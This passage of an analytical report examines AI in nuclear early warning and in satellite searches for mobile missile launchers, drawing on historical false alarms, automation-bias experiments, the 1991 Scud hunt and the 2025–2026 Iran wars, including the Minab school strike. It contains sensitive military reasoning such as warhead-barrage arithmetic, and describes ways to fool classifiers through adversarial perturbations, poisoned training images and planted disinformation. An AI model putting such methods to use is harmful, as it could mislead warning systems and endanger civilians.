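| Two sensors with AI filtering, still independent | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Two sensors with AI filtering, half of false alarms shared | 980 | 50,000 | 2% |

If AI reduced false alarms from each sensor separately, a joint alarm would be far more trustworthy than it is in the second row. But if one model processed the data from both sensors, the same reduction could leave the government worse off than it was with two cruder sensors. Testing each sensor alone would not reveal the difference, because each would give 90% fewer false alarms in both designs.

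### Rare attacks, strange rockets and forged data

No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train detectors on missile tests, space launches, conventional missile attacks and simulations. A detector trained on simulated attacks would probably have classified the 1979 test data as an attack, because that data imitated one. Without real examples, nobody can measure how often a detector would miss a real attack. Testing for false alarms is easier but slow. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per thousand days takes about 3,000 days without a false alarm, or more than eight years, and the software will have changed long before then.

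AI could also misclassify unfamiliar objects. The Norwegian site had launched many scientific rockets, but rarely one in the Black Brant's configuration. Forden and colleagues consider it nearly certain that the Russian radar computers had rules to sound an alarm at what they detected. A modern classifier could use much finer detail than those rules. But if its only categories were known missiles and known space rockets, it would have to put a new object into one of them, possibly with high confidence. Developers can add an "unknown" category, although staff would then have to decide what an unknown object means with perhaps ten minutes left. Podvig thinks the 1980 crews might have done better if their checklists had let them report that they did not trust the display.

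An adversary could also deliberately supply false data. Imitating a missile attack convincingly is hard because the infrared and radar signals would have to match. Inserting false numbers after the data leave the sensors could be easier, and is effectively what the 1980 chip did by accident. The senators who investigated that incident worried that an enemy might feed in "stray and erroneous data" to confuse the command posts. Even alarms that were obviously false could serve this purpose, since a week of them might lead crews to ignore a real one.

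Strategic warning is easier to manipulate, because much of it comes from speeches, news and intercepted messages. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, gave examples in a 2025 article for the Arms Control Association. They include fabricated audio or video of leaders making statements in a crisis, and disinformation that language models tailor to particular warning indicators. An AI system that searches thousands of sources for signs of war could pick up false signs planted in any of them.

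Language models can also make evidence look stronger than it is when they summarise intelligence. An analyst might write that a satellite image "may" show launchers leaving a base. One summary might then say the launchers are probably moving, and a second, based on the first, might list the movement as a fact. If three agencies' summaries all rely on the same image, a reader may also count them as three confirmations. Human staff have always made these mistakes, but software can repeat them in every office at once. In 2025 Shanahan judged language models too brittle and opaque for nuclear intelligence analysis. They have improved a great deal since then, but greater reliability does not address Shanahan's other concern, that leaders may not know AI contributed to an assessment. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

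### Do operators defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Air defence crews have made both errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to the deaths, as did crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

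Horowitz and Kahn tested the tendency on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They could then change their answer after seeing a recommendation attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people who knew a little more and 16% for those who knew most. These figures include both good and bad advice, so they measure how willing people were to follow AI, not how often they made mistakes.

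In the 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier trials, participants could see enough to check the answer. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

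The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched 8.5% of the time when it had been tested extensively and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. But both groups did not follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. The researchers warn that some of this may reflect confidence in a first answer rather than distrust of AI.

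These results are encouraging about training, with some reservations. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar, so training may not explain the whole difference. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no alert. It also tested individuals looking at aircraft, while nuclear warning involves teams, checklists and superiors waiting on the line. Still, a person who goes along with 8.3% of machine errors, as the cadets did, is a useful check. A second independent sensor would be a much stronger one, since in the example it would repeat only one error in a thousand, compared with the cadets' one in twelve.

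More accurate machines may also weaken the human check. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites earlier research in which people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A warning system that was right for ten years would give its crews very little practice at overruling it. Based on case studies of Tesla's driving software, airliners and air defence, the paper recommends changing training, design and procedure together.

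### The case for AI in warning

A program that compared NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data could have exposed the error of 3 June 1980 within seconds, and it would hardly have needed AI. Machine learning would be more useful in a case like 1983, because a rocket plume brightens and moves along a predictable path, while a reflection depends on the positions of the Sun, the clouds and the satellite. With enough recorded examples of reflections, software could learn to reject them far more reliably than the Soviet algorithm did. In a case like 1995, it could check an unexpected radar track against every announced scientific launch.

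Software also doesn't tire. Petrov regularly worked 12-hour shifts, and there were four or five conferences a day on average in 1979 and 1980. A program that immediately explained most of these events would let the crew concentrate on the rest, and it could dismiss a false alarm before bomber crews started their engines.

Several specialists think keeping AI out of warning would be a mistake. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that AI has to run throughout the US nuclear command system. Some Chinese scholars also expect AI to help. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report which argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other. It also describes a 2022 article by a researcher in Dalian who expected AI to make early warning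 more reliable and misjudgement less likely.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two American analysts, argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. Shanahan also accepts that AI could improve early warning, but fears that an error in one model could spread through connected systems before anyone noticed it. Shanahan expects the risks to stability to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces the human role in them. Neither position rules out AI that helps people check a warning.

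It is unclear how far governments have brought AI into nuclear command. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but thought its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. That summer, Saltini and colleagues thought direct integration was probably under way. Their evidence included tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models at American nuclear weapons laboratories, which show interest but are weak evidence about warning systems. In a 2026 War on the Rocks interview, Scharre and Depp said nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

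The safest early use may be a program that looks for reasons to doubt each alarm and shows the crew the raw data behind it. The program would also make mistakes. If it wrongly dismissed 5% of the real attacks detected by a pair of sensors, their combined detection rate would fall from 98% to 93%. A country with submarines safely at sea could accept that. For a country that relies on launching its missiles before they are hit, a dismissed attack could mean losing most of its force, so it has more reason to prefer software that gives too many alarms to software that gives too few.

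## Can satellites and AI find and follow mobile missile launchers?

To destroy a mobile launcher away from its base, an attacker must detect an object the size of a large truck, identify it as a launcher, track it while commanders decide what to do, and strike it before it drives away. If any step fails, the launcher survives. If the attacker succeeded 90% of the time at each of the four steps, and the failures were independent, it would destroy about 66% of the launchers it hunted. At 80% per step, it would destroy about 41%.

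Mobile launchers are much easier to target when they stay at their bases. In the 2026 essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale writes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so a surprise attacker would not need to track them. Finding them would be harder in a crisis, after they had scattered onto roads and into shelters, but pimpale expects satellites and AI to locate most of them even then. However, pimpale assumes the AI of the mid-2030s and concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

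### Cameras and imaging radar

Photographs are the easiest satellite images to interpret. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the 21 SkySat satellites run by the company Planet can photograph a given place six times a day on average. Their resolution is half a metre, so a launcher 20 metres long would be about 40 pixels long. Planet plans to increase this to as many as 30 visits a day, which would reduce the average gap to 48 minutes. A launcher moving at 40 km/h could travel 32 km in that time. Because of darkness and cloud, cameras can photograph land only about 30% of the time. A commander with a weather forecast and a timetable of satellite passes can move launchers when they are unlikely to be photographed.

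Synthetic aperture radar works at night and through cloud, but it covers less area at finer resolution. The Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) calculates this trade-off for four possible American constellations. The largest, with 21 satellites, would have cost $33–46 billion to design, build and launch, and another $33–49 billion to operate for 20 years. At a resolution of 1 metre, it could have imaged about 1.3 million square kilometres a day over North Korea, enough to cover the country ten times. At 0.1 metre, it could have imaged only about 12,700 square kilometres a day, so a single search of the country would have taken more than nine days.

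Coarse images can reveal vehicles but are often too blurred to show what kind they are. The searcher therefore has to scan a wide area first and then look closely at a few suspicious places, which gives the launcher time to leave.

Coverage would also have been intermittent. According to Fetter and Sankaran's summary of the results, the 21 satellites could have imaged a given area at 1-metre resolution 20–40% of the time, with an average wait of seven minutes. Raising the coverage to 75% would have required 88 satellites, with each additional one costing about $1 billion. Congress had already cancelled an earlier radar satellite programme because of its cost.

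Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 that each weighed 85 kg, cost $5–10 million, and could produce images with a resolution of 0.25 metres. But a small radar has less power and a smaller antenna, so it covers less ground. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that one of these satellites can survey about a hundredth of the area per orbit that one of the budget office's could. Matching the coverage of the 21 large satellites would therefore take about 2,100 small ones, at a cost of $10–21 billion. The budget office estimated that buying and launching its 21 would cost $22–27 billion in 2007 dollars, so the small satellites would save a modest amount per square kilometre. The greater benefit is that one of the 2,100 would nearly always be within range.

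A small country is much easier to cover than a large one. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, examines Lieber and Press's estimate that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90% of North Korea's roads on as many as 50 passes a day, or about one every 29 minutes. They calculated that adding eight drones, four of them inside North Korean airspace, would give persistent coverage of about 97%. Loss objects that they count a launcher as found once it appears in the data, which leaves out the work of recognising it. Russia is also about 140 times larger than North Korea, and drones over Russia or China would have to survive strong air defences.

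A country hiding a launcher can cover it with radar-absorbing material, put out decoys, or jam the radar. Jamming is the riskiest of these because other satellites can locate the jammer from its radio transmissions. Even if jamming hides the launcher's exact position, it reveals which valley to search.

### Detecting movement from orbit

Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the frequency shift in their echoes, which is 2v/λ, where v is the vehicle's speed along the line of sight and λ is the radar's wavelength. At the 3 cm wavelength in the budget office's designs, a truck driving at 36 km/h straight towards the radar adds a shift of about 670 hertz. But the satellite is moving over the ground at about 24,000 km/h, which can shift the ground's echo by up to about 450,000 hertz. Software has to remove the ground's echo without also removing the truck's.

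The Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 radar satellites could detect a vehicle moving at 36 km/h in North Korea about 43% of the time on cautious assumptions about the software, and 64% on optimistic ones. For a vehicle moving at 18 km/h, the cautious figure was only about 7%. A driver can escape detection by slowing down, stopping, or driving at right angles to the radar's line of sight. However, ordinary radar imaging works well on parked vehicles, so a searcher with both moving-target and imaging radar can switch to imaging when the vehicle stops, provided a satellite is overhead.

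Following one vehicle is harder than detecting it. The budget office simulated a vehicle driving at random among 0.5 to 2 other vehicles per square kilometre. Its smaller radar tracked the right vehicle for one to four minutes on average, and a larger one for five or six. Tracking ended when the satellite passed out of range or the software confused the target with a nearby vehicle.

The study also considered a launcher that revealed its position by firing. A 95% chance of finding it before it drove off would have required 35 to 50 satellites. In a nuclear war, finding it after it fired would be too late because the missile would already be on its way.

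The technology has improved since then. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected passenger cars moving as slowly as 8 km/h. In 2023, the US Air Force retired the last of its JSTARS radar aircraft, which had tracked ground vehicles since 1991, and the Pentagon planned to give the job to satellites. China launched more than 400 satellites in the two years before May 2024 as part of an effort to use space for military surveillance and targeting. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) says that China's main aim is to track ships and aircraft, and that all the major powers keep their plans highly secret. Neither the United States nor China has published the slowest speed its satellites can detect, how long they can hold a track, or other figures that would show whether they could follow a single truck in 2026.

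### What machine learning and cloud computing change

The budget office's 21 satellites could have imaged about 130,000 sites a day, with an average area of more than 170 square kilometres each. People could not have inspected all those images, so the shortage of analysts long protected launchers almost as much as the shortage of satellites did.

In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) measured how much machine learning could help people search satellite images. They trained neural networks on fewer than 100 Chinese air-defence sites, which typically have four to six launch pads around a command post. Their best network examined 19.6 million image tiles from southeastern China and flagged about 9,300, which a second program grouped into about 2,100 candidate sites. Four people with no experience of image analysis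 then checked the candidates in an average of 42 minutes, or a little over a second per candidate. They were about as accurate as people who searched an equivalent area of 88,640 square kilometres by eye, which took an average of 60 hours according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wanted*.

The experiment is good evidence that software can greatly speed up a search, but weaker evidence about mobile missiles. An air-defence site can be 250 metres across and stays in place, whereas a nuclear missile launcher covers less than a hundredth of the area and may leave before anyone checks the image. Marcum and colleagues note that even for air-defence sites, a single image often cannot show whether the site is in use, because its launchers come and go.

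Software can also compare two images of the same place and flag what has appeared or disappeared, such as fresh tracks outside a tunnel or a vehicle missing from a garrison. This is called *change detection*. *Change Detection in Satellite Imagery With Region Proposal Networks* describes a deep-learning method that compares likely objects in the two images instead of individual pixels, which should make it less sensitive to shadows and seasons. Its developers tested it on computer-generated images of aircraft, so the results are little evidence of how well it would detect camouflaged trucks.

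The largest gain may come from using cloud computing to combine data from different sources. A radio intercept could narrow the search to one valley, and a radar satellite could then image every vehicle there. Bracken expects mobile missiles to become trackable through many such brief detections, including those from drone video, hacked computers, security cameras and mobile phones, rather than through a single super-satellite. If so, the coverage figures for one kind of satellite understate the risk that launchers will be found.

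Speed also depends on where the data is processed. In 2007 a detailed wide-area search with moving-target radar would have produced about 18 gigabits of data a second. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that sending it to the ground through NASA's relay satellites would have delayed it by 40 to 180 minutes, in which a launcher moving at 40 km/h could travel 27 to 120 km. One Starlink communication satellite can now carry 20 gigabits a second. A radar satellite that processed its data in orbit would need far less capacity, because it could send down a list of coordinates instead of the raw echoes. The transmission delay is close to solved, at least for a country that can afford the satellites.

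Launcher crews can make their communications harder to detect by keeping radio silence, using buried telephone lines or lasers, or sending very short bursts on changing frequencies. They can still receive orders without transmitting a signal that could reveal them. Fetter and Sankaran also suggest that generative AI could produce convincing false transmissions, and that a country could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. But a government that never hears from its crews cannot be sure that they are alive, in position and ready to fire.

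### A few launchers among many trucks

If launchers are rare, most alarms will be false even with accurate software, as with attack warnings. Suppose 100 launchers are on the road among 300,000 heavy trucks, and the software recognises 95% of the launchers but mistakes 1% of the trucks for launchers. It will flag 95 launchers and 3,000 trucks, so about 3% of its alarms will be real. If it mistakes only 0.1% of the trucks, the share of real alarms rises to 24%, and at 0.01% it reaches 76%. In each case it still misses five launchers. These figures are illustrative, but a country the size of Russia or China does have hundreds of thousands of trucks.

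People can check the alarms. At the pace of the Missouri experiment, one person could check 3,095 images in about an hour, and 60 people could do it in about a minute. A rich country can easily find 60 analysts, but they can help only if the images show something that distinguishes a launcher from a truck.

Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, doubt that software could learn to tell launchers from trucks well enough. Developers have many pictures of trucks and few of launchers. With 10 launchers in a set of 10,000 images, a program that always answered "truck" would be 99.9% accurate but find no launchers. Training therefore tends to produce software that misses launchers. Developers can add artificial pictures of launchers, but the software may then flag trucks that resemble them. An adversary could also plant misleading images in the training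 data.

Engineers can reduce these problems. They can penalise the software more heavily for missing a launcher than for flagging a truck, though this produces more false alarms. Two years before Loss and Johnson wrote, the Missouri network had learned to recognise air-defence sites from fewer than 100 examples, and image recognition has improved greatly since. Their point about testing has held up better, because an attacker planning a one-time disarming strike could not find out beforehand how the software performs against an enemy that is really trying to hide.

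*AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, an October 2019 reply in War on the Rocks, accepts many of these limits but argues that the software would not work alone. Spies and intercepted messages could narrow the search, drones could take a closer look, and people could check the results. An attacker could also wait for a moment when it happened to know where all the weapons were, so the software would need to work well only for a short time. The reply concedes that AI is unlikely to threaten retaliatory forces from day to day. Loss and Johnson accept that leaders might consider an imperfect capability good enough, especially if they trusted their missile defences too much. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much risk an attacker would take.

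A country can make its mobile launchers nearly impossible for a classifier to identify by disguising them as ordinary lorries. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile whose launcher looked exactly like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran argue that nobody could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads, even in the sharpest satellite images. Better AI would not help, because the images would not contain the information needed to tell them apart. But a nuclear missile usually travels with guards and support vehicles, which might reveal it, and a missile that travels without them is easier to steal.

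An attacker could avoid the problem by watching the garrison gate and following every vehicle that leaves, whatever it looks like. This makes identification easier but makes the attacker depend entirely on tracking. If satellites passed over 50 times a day and the software had a 95% chance of matching the right vehicle on each pass, the chance of still following that vehicle would fall below half after 14 passes, or about seven hours. The hider could shorten that time by sending several identical trucks into a tunnel and out through different exits.

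A hider can also defeat image recognition by exploiting its errors. Researchers have found that changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify a picture, and that a picture altered to fool one network often fools others built by different teams. A hider could therefore practise on its own software without a copy of the attacker's. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 defences that others had recently proposed against such changes, though Fetter and Sankaran report that no known method of fooling networks always works. Most of this research used digital pictures. Painting a real launcher to fool cameras and radars from every angle would be much harder, and its crew would not know whether the paint had worked.

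### Where will the launcher be when the warhead lands?

Suppose an attacker has found a launcher and fires a ballistic missile that takes 30 minutes to reach it. A launcher that leaves at once and drives at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 20 km when the warhead arrives, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If one nuclear warhead destroys a launcher within 3 km, it covers about 28 square kilometres. Dividing the two areas gives about 45 warheads, but the circles must overlap to avoid gaps, so complete coverage would take more than 50. If the launcher has to stay on one road, it could be up to 20 km away in either direction, a 40 km stretch. Each warhead covers 6 km of road, so seven would be enough.

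A barrage takes about vt/r warheads along one road and (vt/r)² across open country, where v is the launcher's speed, t is the time since the attacker last knew its position, and r is the radius of destruction. Doubling the delay doubles the number of warheads needed along a road and quadruples the number needed across open country. The table gives the numbers for other delays, using the same speed and radius and leaving out the overlap.

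| Time since last sighting | Distance the launcher could travel | Warheads for one road | Warheads for open country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 km | 3 | 5 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 4 | 12 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 7 | 45 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 14 | 178 |

The 30-minute row covers only the missile's flight time. If the image was 10 minutes old and leaders took 20 minutes to decide and send the order, the 60-minute row would apply. A submarine firing from nearby would cut the flight time by about half.

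On real roads and terrain, most cases would fall between the last two columns. A vehicle carrying a heavy missile cannot cross forests or soft ground at 40 km/h, but it can usually choose between several roads. From a crossroads where four roads meet, it could be anywhere along 80 km of road, and the attacker would need 14 warheads instead of seven. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that an attacker would need from several warheads to a dozen for each launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if the launcher can use other roads or leave them.

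Those numbers soon exceed any existing arsenal. Attacking 100 launchers would take 700 warheads at seven per launcher, or 4,500 at 45 per launcher. The United States had a little over 1,750 deployed warheads in 2019, according to War on the Rocks. A barrage is feasible against a few launchers on a few roads, as in North Korea, but not against a large force that has dispersed widely.

Updating the missile in flight with the launcher's new position would reduce the number of warheads needed. At 40 km/h, a launcher takes four and a half minutes to travel 3 km. If a warhead received an accurate update less than four and a half minutes before impact and could steer to the new position, one warhead would be enough instead of 45.

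Current American missiles cannot do this. A ballistic missile releases its warheads about ten minutes after launch, after which they cannot change course. An update on the launcher's position just before release would leave 20 minutes of flight, so the attacker would still need about 20 warheads if the launcher could move across open country, or five if it had to stay on one road. The attacker could instead use warheads that steer as they re-enter the atmosphere, which the United States first developed in the 1970s, or hypersonic gliders. Cruise missiles can also manoeuvre, but they would take hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China.

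The radio link is a more serious obstacle. An enemy that broke into it could block the updates or even redirect the warhead. Fetter and Sankaran write that this concern has kept the United States from building its nuclear-armed missiles to receive information after launch. Conventional missiles carry less of this risk, but their radius of destruction is much smaller. A missile that could destroy a launcher only within 30 metres would need either an update in the last three seconds of flight or its own sensor to find the launcher at the end. The attacker would also have to track the launcher throughout the flight, despite the gaps between satellites.

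### Why peacetime practice may mislead

An attacker would train its software mainly on what launchers do in peacetime, when crews drive familiar routes, use their radios, and practise near their bases. Crews might do none of this in a war. Bracken wrote in 2020 that no country had ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, so nobody has pictures of a full dispersal, which is what a searcher would most need to recognise. A defender can also keep its best decoys and camouflage out of exercises so that the attacker has no images of them before the war. It could also deliberately mislead the attacker's software, for example by parking launchers under trees every spring and then using road tunnels in a crisis.

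Small differences between the data a target-recognition program is trained on and the data it is later given can make it much less accurate. In a US Air Force experiment reported in 2021, developers had trained a program on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When testers gave it data from a sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%. Current software would probably do much better on the same test. The inflated success rate is more worrying than the low accuracy, because a commander with no other information would have believed it.

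Engineers can correct such errors during a long war, but an attacker planning a disarming nuclear strike would have no time for repeated corrections. In 1991 the crews of American Patriot air-defence missiles found that Iraqi missiles were breaking up in flight and disrupting the Patriots' tracking software, and it took 11 modifications to make the system work. Fetter and Sankaran cite this as a case of an enemy defeating software without trying.

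Attempts to hide missiles can also reveal them. China put inflatable domes over new missile silos at a training area, which shielded them from the weather and satellite cameras. The domes were so distinctive that outside researchers used them to find three more silo fields within a month, with room for 320 silos, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. Tunnels hide launchers completely, but their entrances don't move, and an attacker who has found them all can watch them or bomb them shut. For tunnels to be safe, a country needs many more entrances than launchers, and it has to build them without leaving telltale heaps of fresh rock outside.

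## What have real hunts for mobile launchers shown, from Iraq in 1991 to Iran in 2026?

No country has hunted another's nuclear launchers in wartime. The closest evidence comes from three campaigns against conventional missiles: the American-led search for Iraqi Scuds in 1991, Israel's 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, and the US-Israeli war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In all three, the attackers largely controlled the air and reduced the number of missiles fired more easily than they destroyed the launchers.

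### The Scud hunt of 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 modified Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Coalition aircraft disabled 64 fixed launch positions in western Iraq in the first days of the war, but Iraq never tried to use them. It fired from mobile launchers. It had about 36 of these, according to *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, an essay by the blogger secretaryrofdefenserock that draws on the official Gulf War Air Power Survey.

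Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 sorties (flights by single aircraft) against Scud targets. About 1,500 were strikes on targets connected with the missiles, including factories, bunkers and road bridges that might shelter a launcher. Another 1,000 or so were patrols that set out to find launchers but bombed something else. Crews reported attacking a mobile launcher only about 215 times.

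Aircrews and special forces claimed to have destroyed about 100 launchers, nearly three times as many as Iraq had. The US Department of Defense, citing the Survey, later reported that most and possibly all of these were decoys, other vehicles, or objects that looked like Scuds to the sensors. Some were fuel trucks on their way to Jordan. The Defense Intelligence Agency could not confirm that American aircraft had destroyed any launchers. After the war, United Nations inspectors could not tell the best Iraqi decoys from real launchers by eye from more than 25 yards away.

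In a test before the war, pilots flying the types of aircraft later used in the hunt found a Scud launcher less than half the time even when they had its exact coordinates, and almost never when its missile was lying flat. During the war, pilots saw a Scud take off on 42 occasions but kept track of the launch point well enough to attack it on only eight.

Even so, Iraq's daily rate of fire fell by about three-quarters after the first ten days. It launched 49 missiles in those ten days and 39 in the following month. The Survey attributed the drop to disruption by aircraft, which threatened the crews and attacked the routes between storage bunkers and launch areas. Iraq increased its fire again in the last two weeks, as one would expect if most of its launchers had survived.

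The 1991 hunt may make mobile launchers look safer than they are. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a 2014 objection by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green that the intelligence and the stakes in 1991 were very different from those in an attack on nuclear forces. American commanders had thought the Scud militarily unimportant and had made no plan for finding the mobile ones. A government that meant to disarm a nuclear enemy would probably prepare for years.

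### Israel's campaign of June 2025

Israel had prepared for years before it fought Iran in June 2025. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* describes how Israeli strikes in 2024 weakened Iran's best air defences. Israeli intelligence had also penetrated the Iranian military and smuggled attack drones into the country. After a few days of fighting, Israel claimed full control of the air and said it had destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force.

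Iran kept many launchers in "missile cities", networks of tunnels under mountains. The rock protected the tunnels, but the entrances were exposed, so Israeli aircraft collapsed some of them, trapping the launchers inside, and hit other launchers as they drove out. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 missiles, while the next waves contained only tens. Over the war, Iran fired about 500 missiles at Israel, and no salvo was as large as its attack of October 2024.

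The figure of 120 comes from Israel itself. If it is right, about two-thirds of the launchers survived a surprise attack by an enemy with excellent intelligence and control of the air. CSIS still considers this campaign a better model for an attack on nuclear forces than the one in 1991, because Israel had far more at stake and combined spies, drones and aircraft in one plan.

### How the hunt worked in 2026

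*The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews*, a March 2026 Financial Times article published in the Irish Times, describes how an Iranian crew launches a missile. Inside a tunnel, soldiers can load the missile and enter its flight data in as little as an hour. At a launch site where they have trained, they can set up and fire in about ten minutes. On a roadside or in a field, steadying the truck and making extra calculations can add as much as 30 minutes.

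Satellites detect the launch and pass its coordinates to drones, fighter aircraft or missile units around the Gulf, and the crew has to hide the launcher before those forces strike.

Iranian air defences had failed again, so drones could wait above the tunnel mouths. The attackers also seem to have closed some entrances to force crews through the few under surveillance. American forces laid mines on roads outside suspected missile bases, according to a Bellingcat investigation that secretaryrofdefenserock cites. Some crews hid their launchers in barns, in thickets and under bridges, but trucks bringing new missiles could reveal the hiding places.

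Much of this involved watching known exits or pursuing launchers whose firing had just revealed their positions. Both are easier than finding a force that has scattered and is keeping quiet.

### AI and the Minab strike

The AI system with the best-documented role in the war is Maven, software from the American company Palantir that combines surveillance data and helps staff select and process targets. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is good evidence of speed, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were mobile launchers, or how many of them Maven found rather than sorted. The Irish Times's account of how the launchers were hunted covers drones, satellites and aircraft but doesn't mention AI. Software may well have helped with the search, but the claim that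 it found launchers human analysts would have missed is still unsupported.

The clearest evidence about AI comes from the first day of the war, when American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, by mistake and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Preliminary findings in March blamed outdated targeting information, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had identified three contributing causes, which The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* summarises as flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's account of the same investigation, Erfan (2026)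 adds staffing cuts to the list and says AI was doing work that had once taken human analysts hours.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

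The Pentagon opened an investigation into the school strike in March. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. In October, officials planned to hold the investigation report until after the November elections, although people familiar with it said it had been nearly complete for months. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The public therefore can't tell whether software misidentified the school or staff accepted an old entry in a target list without checking its date.

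Analysts could have checked a school days before the war because it doesn't move, but a launcher's position can be out of date within minutes. American forces struck 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working in parallel could have spent about 14 minutes checking each target if they left all the checking to that day. If 1% of the entries on such a list were out of date, ten would be wrong. In a disarming strike, each strike on an outdated position could leave a nuclear missile ready to fire and might also kill civilians.

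### How many launchers did the strikes destroy?

Israel claimed in March to have destroyed more than 300 launchers. Analysts guessed that Iran had 100 to 200 left, which would put its losses at 60–75%. Later American estimates of those losses are much lower.

Most of these estimates reached the public through leaks to American news outlets. Kurdistan24's *CNN* relays a CNN report from early April, and Iran International's *Iran retains significant military capability* (2026) relays one by CBS News. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted The Washington Post's account of a CIA analysis, and Khaleej Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reprinted a New York Times report. The most recent launcher estimate is Israeli and comes from World Israel News' *Iran has 2,000 ballistic missiles, is working to rebuild terror proxies* (2026).

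| Date of report | Origin of the estimate | Launchers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Israel | More than 300 destroyed | The Irish Times |
| Early April | US intelligence, via CNN | About half intact, possibly including buried ones | Kurdistan24 |
| 22 April | US officials, via CBS News | About half intact when the ceasefire began | Iran International |
| 7 May | CIA, via The Washington Post | About 75% of mobile launchers retained | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
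| 12 May | US intelligence, via The New York Times | About 70% of mobile launchers still fielded | Khaleej Times |
| 11 October | Israel, via Channel 12 | "Significant portion" restored, usable number uncertain | World Israel News |

The estimates differ partly in what they include. An air force might reasonably count a launcher trapped behind a collapsed entrance as a success because it can't be used that day, but the launcher is still intact. The Pentagon was short of bunker-busting bombs and chose to seal many entrances instead of destroying everything inside. By May, according to Khaleej Times, Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile sites, including 30 of the 33 along the Strait of Hormuz.

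Decoys and repeated hits on the same wreck probably account for some of the rest, although no figure for either is public. NATO made the same mistake in 1999, when it claimed to have destroyed about a third of Serbia's armour in Kosovo. Its own analysts later found fewer than 20 wrecked tanks.

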